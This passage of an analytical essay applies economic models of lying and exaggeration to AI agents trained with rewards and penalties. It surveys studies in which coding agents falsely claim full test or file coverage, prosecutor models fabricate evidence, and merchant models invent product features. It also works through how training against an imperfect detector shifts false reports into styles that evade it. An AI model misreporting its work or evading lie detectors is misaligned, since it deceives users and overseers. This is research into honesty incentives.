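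A fixed fine should produce all-or-nothing lying, although the KL penalty makes the change between the two gradual. Suppose the reference model falsely writes "all tests pass" in 2 per cent of reports, and this claim earns 0.1 more reward than an honest report. If the expected fine is F, training multiplies the odds of the false claim by e^((0.1 − F)/β). With the KL weight β at 0.04, the false claim appears in 20 per cent of reports when there is no fine, 7 per cent when F is 0.05 and 0.2 per cent when F is 0.2. With β at 0.004, nearly every report contains the false claim when F is 0.05, and almost none does when F is 0.15.

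When the penalty exactly equals the gain of 0.1, the agent lies as often as the reference did. This is a simple case of the correction Shapira and colleagues propose, a penalty just large enough to stop training from making a bad behaviour more common. To get fewer false claims than the reference makes, a developer has to set a larger penalty.

Penalizing only checkable claims should push agents towards vague ones. A program can compare "all tests pass" with the record of commands the agent ran, but it cannot easily check "carefully reviewed". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported it had "cross-checked" 240 files, though it had never opened 219 of them.

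To see the size of the effect, suppose the reference writes honest reports 90 per cent of the time, vague ones 8 per cent and false ones 2 per cent. Suppose also that the grader scores vague reports 0.08 higher than honest ones and false reports 0.1 higher. The table shows the trained agent's reports when β is 0.04.

| Grading rule | Honest | Vague | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 52% | 34% | 14% |
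| Expected fine of 0.2 for false reports | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Same fine, and no extra reward for vagueness | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |

The fine eliminates almost all false reports, but vague reports replace many of them. In the last row, the grader assumes the lowest value in a range, as Kartik's sceptical investor does. If an experiment counted only false statements, the last two rows would look almost equally successful.

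### Do learning senders reach equilibrium?

When the grader is frozen, the agent has the ordinary problem of finding the behaviour that gets the most reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment is exact when that player is frozen, but fails when both are learning. Retraining the grader changes the problem while the agent is still solving it, so the two may never reach an equilibrium.

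*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulates simple learning programs playing the cheap-talk game, where lying carries no penalty. Both the sender and the receiver learned from their payoffs. The truth took one of six values between 0 and 1, and the sender had six messages. The programs kept no record of earlier rounds beyond their payoff estimates.

Across 1,000 simulations at each level of bias, play nearly always converged to an equilibrium or something very close to one. Messages became less informative as the bias grew. At biases between about 0.1 and 0.3, the programs settled on the most informative equilibrium or the next best, and more experimentation early on brought them closer to the most informative one. The findings held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of values, messages or actions, or the formula for the payoffs. But when low values were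 more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the sender, and the researchers could not convincingly explain why.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about stability. In its model, only the sender learns gradually. The sender keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message at each true value, usually sends the message with the highest estimate, and occasionally sends one at random. The receiver knows the sender's current behaviour and always makes the best response to it.

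When the two sides had the same interests, all the simulations converged. With 21 possible values, the messages delivered at least 98 per cent of the benefit of full information, even if the sender started by talking at random. But no run reached full information. The sender sometimes experiments at random, so any message might be an accident, and this makes the receiver slightly cautious. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating towards the ends of the scale, even without any conflict of interest.

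Calvano and colleagues prove that when the sender and receiver have a conflict of interest, the sender cannot settle on any equilibrium unless the bias is tiny. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender types with the highest values shared messages, while the lower types kept changing theirs. Each type learned to copy the message of a type above it, which then moved to a higher message. Eventually the sender used the message that the lowest type had abandoned only when experimenting at random. The receiver took this message to mean nothing and responded with 0.5, the average value. That response suited types near the middle, so they adopted the message and the cycle continued.

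The receiver could follow these changes, and both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, so communication can work without convergence. The two studies used different receivers and different numbers of values, so it isn't clear which difference explains why one sender settled and the other cycled.

A real grader may also learn more slowly than either receiver, particularly if developers retrain it only occasionally. Calvano and colleagues prove that their results still hold if the receiver learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would make messages more extreme and less informative, but did not test this.

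In the main simulations of both studies, messages have no literal meaning. Condorelli and Furlan had to relabel the messages after each run to make the results comparable. Such simulations can measure how much information the messages convey, but not inflation.

Calvano and colleagues briefly mention further runs with a natural vocabulary, in which each message stands for one value. They either penalized the sender slightly for departing from this vocabulary or made some receivers take messages literally. The same patterns reappeared, and the sender learned to use the natural vocabulary. They don't report how much the sender exaggerated or how this changed with the size of the penalty. There seems to be no other simulation in which a sender learns while facing a penalty for misreporting, so Kartik's formulas remain largely untested in this setting.

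A squared lying cost might stop the cycle if it were large enough. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and a sender whose true value is 0.4 is telling the truth. The receiver acts on 0.4 but she wants 0.5, so she loses 0.01. The abandoned message would get the receiver to act on 0.5, but if it literally means 0, sending it carries a lying cost of 0.16k. She would gain from switching only if k were below about 0.06.

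### Where the comparison breaks down

A sender in Kartik's model chooses the claim with the best payoff, so an analyst who learned that nobody would ever fine her again would exaggerate more. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's behaviour according to its reward, but the agent doesn't necessarily want reward or weigh the penalty before it writes a report. If it has simply learned a habit, whether of careful reporting or of exaggeration, it may keep that habit after training ends, when its reports are no longer rewarded or penalised.

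Training may also stop before it reaches the best policy. If the algorithm raises the average claim in proportion to the net gain from raising it further, the claim initially rises at a speed that doesn't depend on β, because the penalty for a small departure from the reference is close to zero. Strong and weak penalties therefore produce similar claims at first. Claims keep rising for longer under a weak penalty, so an experiment with little training would underestimate the penalty's effect.

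Outsiders usually don't know the rewards and penalties that shaped an agent, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that, in 12 attempts, most of the coding agents it tested never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. Heavy penalties could explain this, but so could a reference model that rarely made such claims, or a grader that never rewarded them.

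Training may also change the agent in ways that make its false claims harder to detect, which weakens penalties that rely on a detector. Suppose 2 per cent of the reference model's reports are false, and the detector catches half of these. A false claim gains 0.1 if the grader believes it, and the penalty for a detected one is 0.3, so the expected penalty is 0.15. With β at 0.04, the developers would expect training to cut false reports to 0.6 per cent.

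Suppose the false reports come in two equally common styles, and the detector catches 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. The expected fine is 0.27 for the first style and 0.03 for the second. Training almost eliminates the first style and makes the second nearly six times as common. False reports rise to 5.6 per cent of all reports, and the share of them that the detector catches falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that training against an imperfect detector of excessive agreement can exploit the detector's systematic errors. Developers would therefore have to measure again what share of false reports the detector catches, using the trained agent's reports.

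The comparison also assumes that the agent knows what its evidence supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, to test whether a plugin would start. The test passed, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. The agent did run a test, so it may have misjudged what the test established. If so, its claim was not a lie by Sobel's definition, which excludes false claims that the speaker believes.

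If agents misjudge their work at random, some of their reports should be too modest and others too confident. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents. In all nine unsupported final reports, the agents claimed that the work was complete, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which they admitted partial completion or failure. This pattern fits exaggeration, but it also fits agents being systematically too optimistic about their own work.

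A graded penalty could correct a consistent misjudgement if developers measure misstatements against the evidence. Suppose an agent always overrates its evidence by 8 points, and training uses no KL penalty and a c of 0.0008. The agent should still learn to claim 6.25 points more than the evidence supports, which is 1.75 points below its own estimate. If its errors vary unpredictably from task to task, no fixed adjustment can remove them, and the penalty falls on honest mistakes as well as exaggeration.

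## Exaggeration measured in language models

Most experiments on language models count false claims without measuring how far each one is from the truth. They can show whether a model lies more often when lying is rewarded, but not how much it exaggerates. One cheap-talk experiment is closer to the economists' setting because both the truth and the claims are numbers.

### Truth plus bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, where a false claim carries no penalty. Each prompt gave the true value (from 0 to 1), the sender's bias (from 0 to 0.12) and the sender's goal, and asked for one short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. No receiver replied. The researchers instead calculated what a receiver familiar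 with each model's habits could have learned from its messages. They collected 39,569 messages, including those from several later variations.

When the bias was zero, the models reported the true value exactly. When it was positive, they reported the true value plus the bias. For example, if the true value was 0.4 and the bias was 0.12, a typical claim was 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of claims were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias.

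A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so these messages reveal far more than any equilibrium of the game allows. On a scale from 0 (the receiver learns nothing) to 1 (he learns the truth), they scored 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Experimenters have found similar overcommunication in people. The averages exclude one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its replies.

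A sender can add exactly the bias b with or without a lying cost. In the equilibrium with a wary receiver, the sender adds b/k, which equals b when k = 1. A sender who has no lying cost and expects the receiver to believe her also adds b, because he then does exactly what she wants. In general, a sender who thinks the receiver is credulous with probability q adds b/(q + k), so adding b would imply only that q + k = 1. A model might also have worked out the action the sender wants and announced it without weighing anything.

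The likelier explanation is that lying carried no penalty and the receiver was trusting. The prompts imposed no penalty, and it would be a strange coincidence if models from different companies all disliked lying with an intensity of exactly 1. Stressing honesty also made almost no difference, though one would expect it to reduce exaggeration in a model that disliked lying.

Adding a stated penalty to the prompt would not show which explanation is right, because raising k by 1 halves the exaggeration to b/2 under either one. Telling the models that the receiver subtracts b from every claim would reveal more. A sender with k = 1 that already expected this would still add b, while a sender with k = 0 would add 2b.

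The two explanations also make different predictions at the ends of the scale. Suppose the bias is 0.12. With a k of 1 and a wary receiver, a sender whose true value is 0.01 would add only about 0.04, because few senders have lower values that she needs to distinguish herself from. Every sender with a true value above about 0.83 would claim 1. A sender who expected the receiver to believe her would add the full 0.12 until her claims reached 1, at a true value of 0.88. Hasani Balyani and colleagues estimate one slope and one offset for the whole scale, so their estimates cannot show whether claims bunched at the top. The prompts limited the receiver's action to the range from 0 to 1 but not the message, so a model could have claimed 1.05.

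In one variation, the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where each begins and ends. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still named correct ones with any regularity, in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. The other models may therefore have been following the hint rather than working out the equilibrium.

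Naming an interval usually left the sender worse off. With a bias of 0.12, she loses 0.0144 if the receiver decodes her exaggeration and learns the truth, but 0.0496 in the equilibrium where she names an interval. The experiment therefore cannot show whether models would be vague when vagueness benefits the sender.

Other evidence suggests that models do respond to what a lie would gain them. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose one of two actions and then write a message about the choice to another player. Every model misdescribed its action in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that scored better on reasoning tests tended to misrepresent their actions more. But the game has no penalty for lying, and it has no small lies, because a message about which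 of two actions a player chose is either true or false.

### Rewarding satisfied users

In these games, the prompt supplied the bias. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bullshit* that training can make a model exaggerate without such an instruction. They compared shopping assistants based on Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for satisfying users. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's private information stated that the cheapest product had it, stated that it didn't, or left the question open. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the user.

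| What the assistant knew | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Uncertain before | Uncertain after | "No" before | "No" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

The three situations were equally common, so a buyer could have assumed, without asking, a one-third chance that the assistant knew the product had the feature. When the assistant said "yes", that chance was 73 per cent before training but only 39 per cent after it. This fits the prediction that claims bunch at the top when a scale has a maximum.

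The table also allows a rough check of the KL formula. If the reward depends only on what the assistant says, training should multiply the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers by the same factor whatever the truth is. That factor was about 12 when the truth was unknown and 14 when the feature was absent. For the ratio of "yes" to uncertain answers, the factors were 26 and 24. The formula fits less well when the feature was present, with factors of about 3 and 10, but these estimates are imprecise because very few answers in that case were anything other than "yes".

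Liang and colleagues conclude that training increases deception more when the truth is unknown. The ratios suggest that this is because training discouraged uncertain answers more than negative ones, and before training, the assistant mostly gave uncertain answers when it didn't know the truth.

The assistant seems to have kept its knowledge through the training. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims matched those beliefs less closely than before. They attribute this to a weaker commitment to reporting the truth rather than to confusion about it. If those probabilities reflect what the assistant believed, many of its false claims were lies by Sobel's definition.

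The trained assistants also misled users in subtler ways. One was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became 57.8 per cent more common, while unverified claims rose by 55.6 per cent and vague hedging by 26.8 per cent. The researchers estimated that paltering harmed users' purchases almost twice as much as before and became more harmful than unverified claims.

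A penalty for literal falsehood would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. This training included no such penalty, so its results cannot show whether one would push assistants from false claims to paltering. The data also cover only whether an assistant claimed a feature, not how much it overstated that feature.

### Paying for persuasion and penalizing misconduct

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) first trained models without a penalty on dishonesty and then added one. They used criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor worked from a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easier to identify. Apart from a small bonus for following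 the format, its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

Neutral jurors started at a probability of 50 per cent and stubborn jurors at 10 per cent. Against stubborn jurors, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps. The larger prosecutor's average increase went from 37 points to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

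The juror model did not learn during training, and its final estimate averaged about 96 per cent. This was so close to the maximum that its estimates could hardly distinguish strong cases from weak ones, as the theory predicts for a grader that does not learn.

Prosecutors also fabricated evidence more often with stubborn jurors than with neutral ones. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor did so in nearly every game with a stubborn juror and in 73 per cent of games with a neutral one. Economists' models predict larger lies to a doubtful listener, but a prosecutor also has more to gain from a stubborn juror, who starts at 10 per cent. The comparison cannot separate the two effects.

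Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues showed invented claims to the prosecutors and asked whether the claims were true. More heavily trained versions accepted more of them, and prosecutors also accepted more when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked outside one. The shopping assistants' beliefs, by contrast, seemed to persist through training, though the two studies measured belief in different ways.

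The researchers then added a penalty. They listed 11 kinds of misconduct, including false information, misrepresentation, threats and pressing the juror to change its belief, and had a judge model look for each of them. Each kind that appeared in a game lowered the prosecutor's score by 0.3. The juror's probability could rise by at most 0.9, so three kinds would cancel the largest possible gain. The penalty for each kind was the same however often it occurred, so a prosecutor that had invented one fact could invent five more without further penalty. A fixed penalty like this should have more effect on whether the prosecutor lies than on how much it lies.

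After 200 training steps with the penalty, the smaller model used 57 per cent fewer kinds of tactic per game, and the larger model used 55 per cent fewer. Coercion fell more than distortion, the category that includes invented evidence. False information and misrepresentation had been among the tactics most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's belief, which may explain why they were harder to remove.

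The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. Their effect on the juror's belief grew by 27 and 26 per cent during training, compared with about 76 and 132 per cent without the penalty, although the prosecutors trained without it started with a different prompt.

Prosecutors did better when they first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. With the same penalty, their misconduct fell by 72 and 61 per cent, and their persuasive effect grew by 31 and 49 per cent. Without the penalty, the effect of the honest examples largely faded as training rewarded prosecutors for changing the juror's belief. An honest start therefore seems to last only if training keeps rewarding honesty.

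When taught to recognise fabrications, the prosecutors learned to do so almost perfectly, but they still used about as many kinds of misconduct as before.

Wei and colleagues tested one penalty strength against none, so their results cannot show whether misconduct falls smoothly or drops suddenly as the penalty rises. They also counted kinds of misconduct rather than measuring how far claims were from the truth. An experimenter could test Kartik's prediction directly by training the same model under several penalty strengths, using numerical claims, and checking whether its average exaggeration shrinks as the penalty rises without reaching zero.

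The result would also depend on how reliably the penalty was enforced. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that a model's honesty depended on the lie detector's accuracy, how much the model explored during training, and how close it stayed to an honest reference model.

### Merchants who face complaints

A penalty can also affect a model that receives no further training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built simulated markets from real product catalogues, with language models as the merchants. Each merchant saw rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, then wrote a listing. The researchers counted an added feature as fabricated if the full product record did not support it. In most tests, most added features were still fabricated when merchants were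 instructed to be honest, however the instruction was worded.

The simulated platform could not check the products and saw only complaints. Misled buyers sometimes complained, but so did a few satisfied ones. Complaints lowered a merchant's reputation, which reduced its sales.

Under a flat penalty, every complaint lowers reputation by the same amount, so honest merchants lose reputation when buyers complain by mistake. Suppose 5 per cent of satisfied buyers do so. The platform subtracts the complaint rate from a merchant's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, and half of any lost reputation returns each round. An honest merchant then settles at 0.9, where it loses and regains 0.05 each round. If the platform doubles the penalty to deter liars, the honest merchant falls to 0.8. In the experiment, a strong flat penalty left honest merchants with 91 per cent of their normal sales.

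Yang and colleagues avoided this by ignoring complaints up to a rate slightly above the usual rate of mistaken ones, so honest merchants kept all their sales. The researchers also penalised merchants with better reputations more harshly, because they assumed buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less.

Like the penalty-free margin for small errors, this allowance could in theory let a careful merchant escape a penalty by fabricating just enough to stay within it. When the researchers told models to do this, the models overshot badly, and 47 to 77 per cent of their additions were false. The economists' sender works out the limit and stops there, but these models could not. The comparison tests whether models can exploit a known margin, but not whether training would teach them to.

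The researchers compared markets where lying never harmed a merchant's reputation with markets where it did. The reputation penalty alone had almost no effect on the merchants' behaviour. Fabrication fell only when a merchant whose score had dropped also received a note with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its recent changes. The note did not mention honesty. When it stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of false additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

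Yang and colleagues describe this as self-interested honesty. They showed that a neutral note, given at the same times, made no difference with or without the penalty. But no merchant received the effective note without also facing the penalty, so the note's wording may account for much of the effect. A merchant told to reconsider its recent changes might remove its additions even if it faced no penalty for them.

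These merchants had to connect the penalty with their lies from a few rounds of sales figures. Training adjusts a model whether or not it makes that connection, so the weak effect of the penalty alone does not contradict the predictions about training.

Buyer models were also easy to mislead. Given a choice between an honest listing and one with made-up features for the same product, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the dishonest one at least 95 per cent of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose it 80 per cent of the time when it contained one false feature and more often when it contained several. The buyers had no record of past listings from which to learn to discount claims, so this shows how they treat unfamiliar claims, not how they would respond after being misled repeatedly.

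A developer who penalized coding agents for false reports would face the same problem with mistaken accusations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a detector that finds 87 per cent of unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent for a model simply prompted to look for them. If a false claim adds 0.1 to the reward, the penalty needed to cancel the expected gain is about 0.115 with the detector and about 0.17 with the prompted model. But the detector also flags 2.2 per cent of faithful claims. The average report contains about six claims, so if the errors are independent, roughly one fully honest report in eight would be penalized.

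### Overstated work and invented work

Kartik's model describes only exaggeration, as when an agent fixes part of a program and announces that the whole program works. It does not cover making something up, such as reporting a test that the agent never ran.

The same study of coding agents separates the two better than most. In a sample of 435 reports from real programming sessions, 37 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved, and only 4 per cent misreported which actions the agent had taken. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported that the work was done, but had sent it to the wrong place.

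Exaggeration therefore seems much more common than invented actions, at least among the errors that users catch. That sample may overrepresent exaggeration, because users notice a program that doesn't work sooner than a step that never happened. The categories also don't measure how large each overstatement was.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* comes closer to measuring the size of the exaggeration. The study asked 12 models to review sets of files and recorded which files they opened. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of 1,140 attempts. In those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything 53 per cent of the time, didn't mention the gap 27 per cent of the time, and admitted it 20 per cent of the time.

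In the study, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If larger lies carried larger penalties, the agents that had read nearly everything should have made the claim more often. The result fits a fixed penalty, or none, better than one that grows with the lie. The evidence is only suggestive, because agents chose how much to read and some tasks involved far more material than others.

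Readers would struggle to discount these reports correctly. Agents opened every file in 366 attempts and falsely claimed full coverage in 409. Even if all 366 complete reviews were reported as such, only 47 per cent of the claims of full coverage would be true. Agents that made false claims missed 58 per cent of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened every file.

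Counting only false statements can make a model that omits its failures look honest. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 10 per cent of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model, but it did not mention the gap in another 66 per cent and disclosed it in only 24 per cent. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 59 per cent and disclosed the gap in the other 41 per cent. The difference resembles the predicted shift from false claims to silence, but nobody can attribute it to a penalty without knowing how each company trained its model.

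Some agents overstated their success even after seeing evidence against it. In *AgentSWE*, the model Qwen3.6 built a web-research agent and reported that it was complete and that all its citations worked, although a judge had told the model one round earlier that none of the citations matched. Over-optimism about untested work cannot explain that claim, but the model may have failed to take the feedback into account.

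Rewarding honesty on one kind of task does not necessarily make a model honest on others. OpenAI reported that training its o3 model on impossible tasks, and rewarding it for admitting failure, reduced the model's false claims. Its later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed full coverage in 48 per cent of their incomplete file reviews. In 94 per cent, they either made that false claim or did not mention the gap. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test of the training.

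AI companies also measure such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers how honestly models summarise their coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing that document, puts the rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the file-review experiment, however, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The two tests use different tasks and definitions, but the gap between their results suggests that a model's honesty on one task is a poor predictor of its honesty on another.
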